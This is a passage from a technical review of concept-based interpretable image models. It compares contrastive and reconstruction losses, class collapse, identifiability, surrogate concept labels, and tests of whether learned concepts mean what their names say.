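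Later black-box results show the same pattern. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) reports an overall F1, averaged across predictions rather than actions, of 0.665 for its baseline and 0.727 for its best variant. M-SENN scored 0.612 on this metric, and C-SENN has no published figure. The newest scores are harder to compare because methods such as the one in *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) use 15-frame clips rather than single frames.

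C-SENN therefore roughly matched a CBM without using any concept labels, but there is no good evidence that it drives better than a comparable black box.

### Concepts that match no human label

Sawada and Nakamura judged readability from heat maps of the image regions behind each concept, without asking other people. With the supervised contrastive loss alone, the maps became more local, and one concept covered traffic signals and signs. With Barlow Twins added, the regions became even smaller. One concept covered the right side of each object, which they consider useful for right turns, and another covered the bottom of each object, which they consider useful for moving forward and stopping.

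The concepts hardly correlated with one another. The paper attributes this to the supervised contrastive loss, although only Barlow Twins penalises such correlations directly. Whichever loss was responsible, the low correlation resulted from the training objective and is weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful. The number of concepts also made a difference, as a network with 10 focused on larger areas than one with 21.

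More importantly, the concepts hardly correlated with the 21 human labels. The authors think the network relies on properties that annotators did not think of, and that people could learn something new by studying them. This is possible, as BDD-OIA's short list of reasons leaves out much of what a driver notices.

A sceptic would reply that meaningless concepts would also fail to match the labels. A heat map shows where a concept is but not what it means. "The right side of each object" describes the map, but passengers would not accept it as a reason for turning. Sawada and Nakamura note that many concepts still span several objects, and they expect to need psychologists to work out what makes a concept readable.

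Researchers could test the optimistic reading by having people name the concepts and then checking those names on new frames. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* has a suitable score, the joint F1, which counts a prediction as correct only if both the action and the reason are right. The paper treats 33 of the 84 possible action-reason pairs as logically valid. C-SENN can't be scored this way until someone matches its concepts to reasons, and the low correlations suggest that few would match.

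### Contrast or reconstruction

In *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained the same network, BotCL, with either a SENN-style decoder or a contrastive loss. The work on C-SENN lacks this comparison.

BotCL learns one vector for each concept and compares it with the features at every position in the image to produce an attention map of where the concept is present. The concept's value is its total attention, mapped to a range of 0 to 1. A single layer of weights then uses these values to make the prediction.

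The contrastive loss works on pairs of images. It rescales the concept values to run from −1 to 1, ĉ = 2c(x) − 1. The loss for a pair is −log σ(ĉ·ĉ′) if the two images have the same class and −log(1 − σ(ĉ·ĉ′)) if they don't, where σ is the logistic function. Suppose there are three concepts, each fully present or absent. Two images of the same species that agree on all three have a dot product of 3 and a loss of 0.05. If they disagree on one, the dot product is 1 and the loss rises to 0.31.

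| Network (accuracy) | CUB | ImageNet, 200 classes | MNIST | Synthetic shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 73.1% | 78.6% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| SENN | 64.2% | 67.3% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| BotCL with decoder | 69.3% | 72.0% | 98.3% | 78.5% |
| BotCL with contrastive loss | 74.0% | 79.5% | 98.0% | 99.8% |

The contrastive version was much more accurate on everything except digits, as Wang and colleagues had expected. The strokes of a 7 are nearly always in the same place, so a decoder can redraw the digit from a list of which strokes are present. But a bird's head can be anywhere in a photograph, and a decoder can't recover its position from 50 concept values. With more than 200 classes, however, BotCL was less accurate than the ordinary network.

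Wang and colleagues note that it is odd for the contrastive loss to help, since it uses the same class labels as the label predictor. The gain was largest on the smaller datasets, which suggested to them that the loss helps the network form concepts from few examples. The loss may also help simply by giving the concept encoder more training on the classes.

The synthetic images allow a direct check of the learned concepts because the shapes in each image are known. Each image contains several of 15 shapes, only five of which determine the classes. BotCL's concepts covered those five shapes well (completeness 0.925), but one concept often covered more than one shape (purity 0.744). K-means, a standard method for clustering similar features, produced purer concepts (0.978), but classification with them was only 74.7% accurate. BotCL was more accurate even though its concepts were more mixed,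 but the two methods differ in more than the loss.

Wang and colleagues also had 20 to 30 online workers per concept look at the highlighted regions and choose phrases that described them, or answer that none did. For birds, the workers found a consistent theme in 87% of responses, compared with 95% for regions the researchers had marked by hand and 21% for random scribbles. Two workers chose the same phrase 53% of the time, compared with 60% for the hand-marked regions and 20% for the scribbles. This is much better evidence of readability than C-SENN's heat maps. But the workers saw only one version of BotCL, so the study doesn't show whether the contrastive loss produced the result. The attention maps, which restrict each concept to a region, may matter more.

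*DDxBasis* (2026) develops that part of the design for medical images. Its concepts compete for image regions at every layer of a frozen encoder. Each concept captures both the average and the variation of the features in its region, so it can respond to texture or to the symmetry of a lesion's border. All the weights are zero or positive, so no concept can count against a diagnosis.

On street scenes, a comparison from the 2026 ESANN conference favoured reconstruction. Paulke, Hansen and colleagues, in *Local Concept Embeddings in the Context of Self-Supervised Learning*, trained one type of encoder in three ways on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs from 50 German cities:

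- **Contrastive:** Barlow Twins, with crops, flips and colour changes as the second view.
- **Generative:** a denoising autoencoder, which removes noise that the researchers had added to the image.
- **Predictive:** the network sees one square of a 3 × 3 grid and guesses its position.

For each image and each of five object types, they then computed the direction in the encoder's features that best picked out the object. If the encoder separates concepts well, the directions for "car" should cluster together, away from those for "person".

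| Training | Clustering errors | Separability ratio | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 51% | 2.52 | not given |
| Predictive | 24% | 2.88 | 0.349 |
| Barlow Twins | 15% | 2.95 | 0.421 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0% | 5.35 | 0.457 |

The separability ratio is higher when clusters are tight and far apart. The segmentation score measures, from 0 to 1, how well the encoder's features help to label every pixel. Barlow Twins represented roads and vegetation well. It mixed up cars and people, probably because the two often appear together, and this confusion is especially serious in a driving network.

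These results are compatible with BotCL's. Paulke and colleagues studied large encoders without a concept layer, and a wide encoder can store where everything is, whereas BotCL's decoder had to reconstruct a photograph from 50 numbers. Reconstruction therefore seems to help when the representation is large enough to hold the image's details, but to hurt when it is as small as a short list of concepts. Paulke's version of Barlow Twins also lacked C-SENN's object masks, and the photographs were only 128 × 256 pixels, which makes pedestrians tiny.

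Sarkar and colleagues offer an alternative to contrastive losses for concept networks. They rotate each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train the network so that the angle can be predicted from its concepts. This requires neither reconstructing the image nor comparing it with others.

### Concepts that carry over to other kinds of picture

A concept such as "round face" should apply to both a drawing and a photograph of a clock. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, used this as a test of concepts learned with a contrastive loss. They trained networks on many pictures of one kind and a few of another, then measured accuracy on the second kind. Their datasets included Office-Home, which has 65 classes of everyday objects shown in art, clip art, product pictures and photographs, and VisDA, which has 12 classes shown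 in 3D renderings and photographs.

Their network is a SENN with three additions:

- A selection network also predicts the answer from the concepts alone. For objects, its output makes up 20% of the prediction.
- A contrastive loss pulls together the concept values of altered copies of one image and pushes them away from those of other images. It has nearly the same form as the supervised loss above but, in principle, doesn't use the class labels.
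- Prototype grounding keeps a typical list of concept values for each class, averaged from a few example images of both kinds, and penalises each image for its distance from the list for its class.

A further small penalty pulls same-class images of one kind together.

Adding the contrastive loss to a network that already had grounding raised accuracy from 55.2% to 58.7% for transfer from art to clip art, and from 49.5% to 53.4% for transfer from 3D images to photographs. All 12 Office-Home transfers improved, but by only 1.6 points on average.

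Sinha and colleagues did not test the contrastive loss without grounding in their main experiments because they thought removing grounding would defeat the purpose of keeping concepts consistent. Their appendix tests a close variant that sets the grounding weight to zero but keeps the small same-class penalty. The averages here are calculated from their published scores.

| Training | Art to clip art | Average of 12 transfers |
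|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 54.0% | 66.2% |
| Grounding only | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| Contrastive loss, no grounding | 53.3% | 66.1% |
| Both | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Both, grounding ten times stronger | 54.0% | 64.6% |

On average, the network with both the contrastive loss and grounding beat the ordinary network by about one point, while networks with only one of them did not beat it. The contrastive loss thus seems to help transfer only when combined with grounding.

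The baselines deserve some caution. On Office-Home, the ordinary network and the researchers' own reconstruction of Sawada and Nakamura's hybrid have exactly the same accuracy in all 12 transfers, which would hardly ever happen with separately trained networks.

Sinha's team also measured how consistent the concepts are within a class, using the Jaccard index (overlap divided by union) of the concepts active in two images of the same class. Grounding raised this score considerably, for example from 0.42 to 0.59 for one set of transfers to photographs. Adding the contrastive loss then changed it by at most 0.02 on any dataset.

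Two headings in the table of these scores appear to be swapped, even in the published version. The columns under DomainNet, a third dataset, include art, which only Office-Home has, and the columns under Office-Home include sketches, which only DomainNet has.

### When a concept only encodes the class

Treating same-class images as related has a more basic problem. The easiest way to give them the same concept values is to make each concept stand for a class. Suppose a network has three classes and three concepts, and each concept is 1 for one class and 0 for the others. Same-class images then have identical concept values, so the supervised contrastive loss is low. Each concept has the same value in both views of an image and is never active with another concept, so the Barlow Twins loss, as C-SENN computes it, is exactly zero. The network also classifies every image correctly, but its explanations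 only repeat the class, such as explaining that an image shows an alarm clock because the "alarm clock" concept is active.

This network would get a perfect overlap score of 1 on the measure Sinha and colleagues use. The risk is greatest when there are as many concepts as classes, which is the setup they chose so that each class would have at least one concept. Increasing the number of concepts from 65 to 256 or 512 did not change the accuracy on Office-Home. This would be expected if the network relied only on 65 class detectors, although the researchers conclude only that a few concepts hold the relevant information.

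The score is also flawed because it never compares images from different classes, so a network that activated every concept for every image would also score 1. Something like this may have happened when Sinha and colleagues ran BotCL on digits. With MNIST as the target, BotCL's overlap score was 0.93, but its accuracy was only 17% when it was trained mainly on one other digit collection and 38% when it was trained mainly on a second. SENN's overlap score was lower, at 0.81, but its accuracy was 73% and 92%.

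Some examples suggest that the concepts don't just encode classes. One concept from Sinha's network responded to round faces, including those of alarm clocks and old telephones, and another to the flat screens of televisions and monitors. In BotCL, one concept covered the yellow head of a yellow-headed blackbird. When Wang and colleagues set it to zero and searched for the most similar photographs, they got more black-headed birds. These concepts apply to several classes, or to one part of an animal, as a good concept should. But we can't tell from a few examples how many of the other concepts are like them.

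BotCL has fewer concepts (50) than bird species (200), so it can't have a separate detector for each species, but it could still represent each one by an arbitrary combination of concepts. C-SENN has 21 concepts, more than the 16 possible combinations of its four yes-or-no actions, so some concepts could merely encode actions. For example, a concept that meant "a right turn is possible" might well produce a heat map that highlights the right side of objects.

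Theorists had already described the general effect as class collapse. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) defined it as the point at which all examples of a class have the same representation, and derived conditions for avoiding it. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) found that, as collapse developed, networks first learned the features that distinguish subgroups within a class and later forgot them.

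A useful explanation distinguishes those subgroups. The class "stop" includes frames with a red light and frames with a pedestrian, and a passenger wants to know which one caused the stop. A fully collapsed network has the same concept values for both, so it would stop correctly in both cases but give the same reason for each.

Sinha's appendix reports lower accuracy when concept values come close to collapse. With grounding ten times stronger, the average distance between an image's concept values and its class prototype fell from about 0.25 to 0.01, and average accuracy dropped by almost three points.

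Using altered copies of the same image instead of same-class images avoids this problem but can cause feature suppression, in which easy features unrelated to the class keep the network from learning harder, relevant ones. If every frame from one camera has the same tint, the tint may be enough to tell altered copies of a frame from frames shot by other cameras, so the network may learn less about traffic lights. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* describes feature suppression and gives a theoretical argument for combining both kinds of contrastive loss.

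### Why the losses cannot pick out single concepts

Even without collapse, a low contrastive loss doesn't guarantee that each concept stands for one property. Identifiability is whether training can recover the true underlying properties, and a small calculation gives part of the answer for these losses.

The supervised contrastive loss depends on the concept values only through dot products, which don't change when the same rotation is applied to every list of values. For example, if the concepts are "red light" and "pedestrian", a frame with only a red light has the values (1, 0), and a frame with only a pedestrian has (0, 1). After a rotation by 45 degrees, the values are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The second concept then responds equally to red lights and pedestrians, but the loss is the same. A weighted sum of the concept values can also give the same answers if its weights are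 rotated in the same way.

Although the Barlow Twins loss evaluates each concept separately, it can't always distinguish the concepts from mixtures of them. If the concepts are uncorrelated, have equal variance and agree perfectly across views, any rotation preserves these properties and the loss stays at zero.

Something other than the contrastive loss has to favour one rotation over the others. BotCL keeps its values between 0 and 1, which excludes the rotated version above because it includes −0.71. It also penalises values in the middle of that range. Sparsity and attention maps also help. The most direct solution is to label a few examples.

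### Adding a few concept labels

CLIP was itself trained with a contrastive loss, which matched whole images with their captions. In *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured how well CLIP recognises expert concepts. A classifier built on its scores for the 312 bird attributes identified species with 75.84% accuracy, but the scores themselves had a concept accuracy of only 24.43%. CLIP tended to assign a bird's main colour to all its parts, so it also labelled an orange bird's throat, forehead and wing as orange.

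To correct this, they added a small trainable layer that adjusts CLIP's scores. It learns from three losses at once: the species error, the concept error for the few images with concept labels, and a contrastive loss that pulls together the concept scores of same-class images. The contrastive loss is supposed to spread information from the labelled images to the unlabelled ones.

| Dataset | Concept accuracy, CLIP | Concept accuracy, adjusted | Class accuracy, CLIP | Class accuracy, adjusted | Class accuracy, black box |
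|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 24.43% | 63.53% | 75.84% | 81.45% | 79.21% |
| RIVAL (objects) | 58.85% | 77.48% | 95.63% | 98.47% | 99.47% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 49.02% | 81.13% | 90.14% | 93.20% | 94.00% |

The improvement required nine labelled images per class for birds, about 30% of the available labels, and 0.1% and 1.4% of the labels for the other two datasets. On microscope images of white blood cells, with half of the labels, accuracy on 31 attributes rose from 42.56% to 64.19%, close to a black-box model's 66.11%. *Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also uses contrastive training to build concept models on CLIP, but it adjusts CLIP's encoders.

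The contrastive loss also risks class encoding, where concept scores reflect the species rather than what the image shows. With the loss, the spread of concept scores within a species fell from 0.19 to 0.08, and the distance between species more than doubled. Selvaraj and colleagues count both changes as improvements, which is right if the scores also move closer to the truth, as they did on average. But the loss pulls a bird's "yellow belly" score towards that of other birds of its species even when the bird is photographed from behind and its belly isn't visible.

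The loss also couldn't separate species whose concepts are nearly the same. The adjusted network misclassified 27 of 30 California gulls, 13 of them as western gulls. Selvaraj and colleagues found that the two species had almost identical concept scores and that even their human labels were very similar. They added 128 concepts written by a language model, 32 for each of four easily confused species, which reduced the errors on California gulls to 14.

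The paper does not report results without the contrastive loss, so most of the gain in concept accuracy may come from the labels. The closest comparison is with LaBo, an earlier CLIP-based method trained on the same labels. Both methods identified species about equally well, but the contrastive method recognised concepts better, especially when labels were scarce. The two methods also differ in which layers they train, and the paper attributes the advantage to both the added layer and the contrastive loss.

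## Whether the concepts mean what their names say

Selvaraj and colleagues' CLIP-based bird classifier identified most species correctly but got most of its concepts wrong. A label predictor can work well with badly named concepts because it only needs values that contain enough information about the label. Even random mixtures of a network's features can contain that information.

### Why random concepts classify well

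Suppose a network has just two features, h₁ and h₂, and computes its answer from their sum. Someone inserts a concept layer with weights chosen at random, which happens to give

c₁ = 2h₁ + h₂ and c₂ = h₁ − h₂

Neither concept means anything, but together they still determine the features, since h₁ = (c₁ + c₂)/3 and h₂ = (c₁ − 2c₂)/3. A label predictor with weights of 0.67 on c₁ and −0.33 on c₂ therefore gives the original sum. If the concepts were named "yellow belly" and "black crown", this weighted sum would look like an explanation.

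A network with 2,048 features might seem to need 2,048 random concepts, but far fewer can be enough because the features tend to vary together. Schmalwasser and colleagues proved this for the case in which every list of features is a combination of m fixed patterns, the columns of a matrix U. If P is the random matrix that produces k concepts, so that c(x) = Ph(x), and k is at least m, the features are almost certain to be exactly recoverable:

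h(x) = U(PU)⁺c(x)

Here ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which undoes the multiplication by PU. So if 50 patterns account for all 2,048 features, 50 random concepts lose no information. Real features probably lie near a curved surface instead. In that case, a known theorem implies that the number of random concepts needed to preserve distances grows in proportion to the surface's dimension, but only logarithmically with the number of features.

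Schmalwasser and colleagues tested random concepts on CUB, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of synthetic images. As they added more random concepts, accuracy approached that of the network without a concept layer, and a simple decoder rebuilt the features with less error. Models with real concepts, taken from labelled images, ConceptNet or GPT-3, did only slightly better than models with the same number of random ones. This fits the "bird pizza" test of M-CBM, in which meaningless phrases did about as well as real concepts once enough of them contributed.

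### Testing concepts with the correct rule

This is why the definition of concept faithfulness that Schmalwasser and colleagues use leaves out the final answer. In symbols, a faithful concept encoder minimises

E[L(c(x), c*)]

where c* stands for the true concepts, L measures the error and the average E is over images from the task itself. This is a relative standard. If the features contain little information about belly colour, even the best possible encoder will often be wrong about it. The definition also ignores how the encoder gets its values, so a "tail colour" concept that reads the colour off the bird's head can be faithful as long as head and tail match.

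Checking the definition requires true concept labels, which the synthetic Elements dataset provides. Each image shows one object with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. The researchers trained concept encoders on different images and labels, then predicted the class both with a trained label predictor, as usual, and with the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes. The rule works only if the concept values match their names. Guessing would be right 1 time in 36, about 3%.

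| Training images and concept labels | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, trained label predictor | Task accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually distant images, such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
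| Task images, 25% of true labels flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, CLIP labels | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, DINOv3 labels | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, Grounding DINO labels (VLG-CBM) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

None of the failures showed up in the trained label predictor's accuracy. With concepts learned from distant images, the predictor was always right, while applying the correct rule to the same concepts gave the right label only 21% of the time.

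Concept accuracy is not a complete guide either. VLG-CBM's was 85%, but applying the correct rule to its concepts gave answers hardly better than chance. One reason may be that most concepts are absent from any one image. If three of ten concepts are present, an encoder that never detects anything is still correct on 70% of them. The encoder with 70% concept accuracy, by contrast, allowed nearly perfect answers, perhaps because it still gave the right colour a higher value than the other colours.

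### Concepts learned from other images

The encoder trained on distant images had correct labels and was 98% accurate on images like its training images. It failed because "striped" looked different in the task. The same problem could affect methods such as that of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who took concepts from one collection of skin images and used them on another.

Schmalwasser and colleagues apply a result from the theory of domain adaptation, which limits how much worse a concept can get when it moves to new images:

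error on task images ≤ error on training images + ½d + a + b

The divergence d measures how different the two sets of images look to the network. The term a allows for the limited number of examples, and b is the best single encoder's combined error on both sets. The paper treats b as negligible because it assumes that the concept has the same meaning in both sets.

To estimate d, they train a simple classifier to tell from the features which set an image belongs to. If its error rate is ε, then d is about 2(1 − 2ε). A classifier that guesses has an error rate of 0.5, so d is 0. An error rate of 0.1 gives a d of 1.6, which adds 0.8 to the bound on the concept error. That error can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound then guarantees almost nothing.

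The divergence is more useful for comparing possible sources of concepts. Across the Elements image sets, it correlated above 0.9 with the increase in concept error. The correlation was above 0.85 in a test with CUB and Broden, an image collection with labelled objects, parts and textures. But that test matched CUB's "upperparts" with Broden's "body", which are not quite the same, so the assumption of a shared meaning is doubtful there.

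A practical advantage is that the task images don't need concept labels. A hospital could use the divergence to check whether a borrowed concept is likely to work on its own scans, but the divergence could be low even if two groups of doctors use a term differently.

### Random and systematic label errors

Surrogate labels come from a vision-language model that labels the task images themselves, which avoids a change of images, but these labels can be wrong. In the Elements test, however, randomly flipping a quarter of the true labels did much less damage than using labels from CLIP.

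Schmalwasser and colleagues explain this with a short derivation for encoders that consist of a single layer of weights. Let δ(x) be the surrogate label minus the true label. Training on surrogate labels ends when the average of

(c(x) − surrogate label) × hⱼ(x)

is zero for every feature hⱼ. Training on true labels ends when the same holds with the true label in place of the surrogate. The difference between the two averages is the average of δ(x)hⱼ(x). If that is zero for every feature, both kinds of training lead to the same encoder, however many labels are wrong.

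Suppose a feature is 1 in photographs of water and 0 elsewhere, and the labelling model makes ten mistakes about boats in the water photographs. The errors cancel if five are false positives and five are false negatives, but if all ten are false positives, they add up and train the "boat" concept to respond to water.

Random flips don't quite satisfy the condition. When a quarter of the labels flip, the average label is 0.75 where the concept is present and 0.25 where it is absent, so the encoder learns values that are too close to 0.5. They are still on the correct side, which fits the 98% concept accuracy in the table.

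The errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO were systematic on both Elements and CUB, since they correlated with the network's features much more than random errors did. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest using this correlation to choose a labelling model. But Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation on Elements (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), and its concepts did by far the worst with the correct rule. The measure also requires true concept labels, and surrogates would be unnecessary if those were available for every image.

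The 4% result for VLG-CBM may partly reflect a mismatch between its detector, Grounding DINO, and the dataset. Grounding DINO was trained on natural photographs, while Elements consists of geometric shapes on white backgrounds. It labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but often failed to find other concepts. It does much better on bird photographs.

### Expert labels and model labels compared

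Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared surrogate labels with labels that were made by people or otherwise known, using three datasets. Shapes3d has computer-drawn objects with 42 concepts, and the task is to detect a red pill shape. CelebA has photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts, such as "eyeglasses", and the task is to predict the person's recorded gender. CUB has its usual 112 concepts. Every method used the same concepts, so differences in the results could not come from the choice of concepts.

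They first checked the labels themselves. The table gives precision, the share of detections that are correct, then recall, the share of true cases found. LLaVA-Phi3, a small multimodal model, answered a yes-or-no question about each concept.

| Source of labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
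| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

All three models did badly on Shapes3d, even though its concepts are simple colours, sizes and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that its artificial images, like those in the Elements test, differ too much from the images the models learned from. CLIP's figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used true labels to set each concept's threshold.

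Grounding DINO's result on CUB is surprisingly good for concepts as subtle as "buff upper-tail". This may be partly because VLG-CBM searches only for attributes listed for the species in the photograph, so almost every detection agrees with CUB's species-wide labels.

The researchers then trained networks on these labels. The task score is F1, and the concept score measures how well each concept's value separates images with the concept from images without it.

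| Network | Shapes3d: task | Shapes3d: concepts | CelebA: task | CelebA: concepts | CUB: task | CUB: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, expert labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| CBM, LLaVA-Phi3 labels | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

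The label-free CBM performed nearly as well as the expert-labelled one on Shapes3d and CUB and better on CelebA, but its concepts were far worse on all three datasets. VLG-CBM's concepts were good only on CUB, where its labels were good.

The concept scores look more like areas under a precision-recall curve than areas under the ROC curve, which is how Debole and colleagues describe them. Guessing gives an area of 0.5 under the ROC curve, so an average of 0.25 would mean that the concepts were mostly reversed, which is unlikely. Under a precision-recall curve, guessing gives roughly the concept's frequency. Higher is better on both measures, so the ranking of the networks still holds.

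Besides leakage, the study measured disentanglement and impurity. Disentanglement is 1 if each learned concept helps to predict only one true concept, and 0 if it helps to predict all of them equally. With two true concepts, a learned concept with 90% of its predictive importance for one and 10% for the other scores 0.53. Impurity compares how well the learned concepts predict one another's true values with how well the true concepts predict one another. It is low if, for example, the learned concept "beard" predicts whether someone is bald no better than actually having a beard does. The expert-labelled CBM had the best values of both measures on every dataset. On CelebA, its disentanglement was 0.74, while the others scored between 0.21 and 0.39.

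Debole and colleagues found that, across 75 trained networks, the concept score correlated strongly with disentanglement (0.86) and with impurity (−0.76, since low impurity is good). Leakage did not correlate strongly with the other quality measures, and task accuracy was a poor indicator of concept quality. On CelebA, networks with better task scores even tended to have worse concepts. The abstract's conclusion that concept accuracy and quality are not strongly correlated is broader than these results support. The 75 networks were five runs each of 15 combinations of method and dataset, so they provide less evidence than 75 independent results would.

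Better labels therefore seem to produce better concepts, but a model can answer accurately without having good concepts. The study also indirectly supports the argument about random concepts. The original versions of the methods used longer concept lists for CUB (370 concepts for the label-free CBM and 723 for VLG-CBM) and had higher accuracy. Debole and colleagues suggest that a longer list lets more information about the species through.

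### Where a concept looks

A concept can have the right value for the wrong reason, so several researchers have examined which pixels its value depends on. A saliency map uses a calculation that runs backwards through the network to estimate which pixels most influence a concept's value, and highlights them.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, made saliency maps for CBMs trained on CUB. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. The maps for "leg color" missed the leg with all three methods they used, even though they chose pictures for which the network had predicted the concepts correctly. Independent training did not help, so the cause can't simply be that the encoder adapted its concepts to the species task. But Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to concept layers.

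A map that looks right can also mislead. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) gives the example of a "dagger-shaped bill" concept whose map highlighted a plausible region. Maps of other concepts for the same image highlighted the same region, so the network was not singling out the bill for that concept. It therefore helps to compare the maps of several concepts for each image.

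Sawada and Nakamura replied to Margeloiu's team by pointing to the sensible maps from their driving network. They attribute the difference to the pretrained layers, since the maps stopped matching the concept names when Inception-v3 replaced the street-scene detector. This is reasonable evidence that poor maps are avoidable, although it consists of a few example frames. In one frame with a map for "traffic light is red", the light was green, so a map can highlight the traffic light without showing whether the concept distinguishes red from green.

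Another possible cause is the way people label the data. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) tested this with pictures of three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards, and the task was to name the poker hand. When the cards appeared in many combinations, 70% to 80% of each concept's positive relevance fell on the correct card. For an ordinary network trained without card labels, the share was 30% to 40%, about what an even spread over three cards would give.

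They then imitated CUB by always showing the same three cards for each type of hand. The concepts were still 99.99% accurate, but most no longer depended on the right card. For example, the two and four of hearts appeared only together, so the network could detect either one from the other. The four of clubs appeared in two different hands, and its concept did depend on the correct card. The concept for the five of clubs seemed to as well, but other concepts also depended on that card.

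This result was weaker on chest X-rays. Furby and colleagues compared outlines drawn by two radiologists with the maps for findings such as an enlarged heart. When each X-ray had its own labels, the maps of different concepts were distinct, but even for the best concept slightly less than 40% of the relevance fell inside the outline. When all training images in a group had the same labels, the maps of all the concepts looked alike. Those networks also had far fewer training images, which may account for some of the difference.

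### Changing the rest of the picture

A more direct test is to change the image and see whether the model's prediction of a concept changes. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) consider the region of the image that determines whether a concept is present, such as the tail for "tail colour". A concept respects locality if changes outside that region don't affect the model's prediction of it.

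Their first test covers part of the image with a black patch. For each concept j, it compares two averages:

- the change |cⱼ(x′) − cⱼ(x)| when the patch covers the concept's own region
- the same change when the patch covers the region of a different concept that doesn't overlap with it

The first should be large and the second close to zero. COCO is a collection of everyday scenes, and the concepts are ten types of object.

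| Network | Images | Own region covered | Other region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | Synthetic shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| CBM | COCO | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CBM | CUB | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM | CUB | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding model | Synthetic shapes | 0.380 | 0.355 |

Covering one part of a bird rather than another made almost no difference. In one example, hiding the tail did not change the predicted tail colour, probably because the network inferred it from the head and body. Training on CUB encourages this, because a photograph keeps its tail-colour label even when the tail is not visible. The patches on CUB were approximate, because the dataset gives only a centre point for each body part. Patches of the average colour led to the same conclusion.

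Raman and colleagues also proved that such guessing can be accurate. Suppose a network knows some concepts perfectly and these provide s clues about another concept. Each clue points to the right value with a probability of at least 1 − α and is present in at least a share β of the images. The network can then predict the other concept without looking at it, with an error of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ

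The second term covers images with no clues, assuming the clues are independent. With α = 0.05, β = 0.3 and ten clues, the error is at most about 8%. A model can therefore predict concepts accurately while ignoring the relevant part of the image.

The second test leaves the concept's own region alone and searches for the alteration of all the other pixels that changes the concept's value most. On the synthetic shapes, where the shapes on the two sides are independent, seven-layer networks had perfect accuracy, but the average change was above 0.9 out of 1. The average change was smaller in shallower networks but never below 0.4. The CBM in the first row of the table had the worst possible score, 1.0, despite its good result with patches. This test therefore measures how easily someone could manipulate a concept, which may have little to do with how the concept behaves on ordinary pictures.

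The third test uses only real images. It compares each image with another that has the same true value of the concept but the most different predicted value. Training on more varied combinations of concepts improved this score, which agrees with the playing-card results. But two photographs of yellow bellies also differ in the bellies themselves, so a bad score may reflect an ordinary prediction error.

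Based on their results, Raman and colleagues recommend models that represent each concept with several numbers, such as concept embedding models, but the evidence for this is mixed. On the synthetic shapes, such a model reduced the worst-case score from 1.0 to 0.72. In the patch test, however, it hardly distinguished a concept's own region from others, while the ordinary CBM distinguished them well.

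They also found that impurity scores do not distinguish networks that respect locality from those that don't. A concept may carry no extra information about other concepts and still depend on the wrong pixels, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

### Concepts without a name or a correct value

Most of these tests only work if we know what a concept is supposed to mean. An unnamed concept has no true value to compare it with, no correct rule to apply and no region to cover, so much of this evidence cannot be collected for SENN's concepts or for the unnamed part of hybrid models.

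If the dataset has labels for some human concepts, researchers can look for matches. Sawada and Nakamura take each human concept, find the learned concept that correlates with it best and average the results:

r̄² = (1/k) Σⱼ maxᵢ r²(c*ⱼ, cᵢ(x))

Here k is the number of human concepts. A high score is good evidence that single learned concepts correspond to human ones, although a network with more concepts is more likely to produce a match by chance. A low score is harder to interpret, as it was for C-SENN's concepts.

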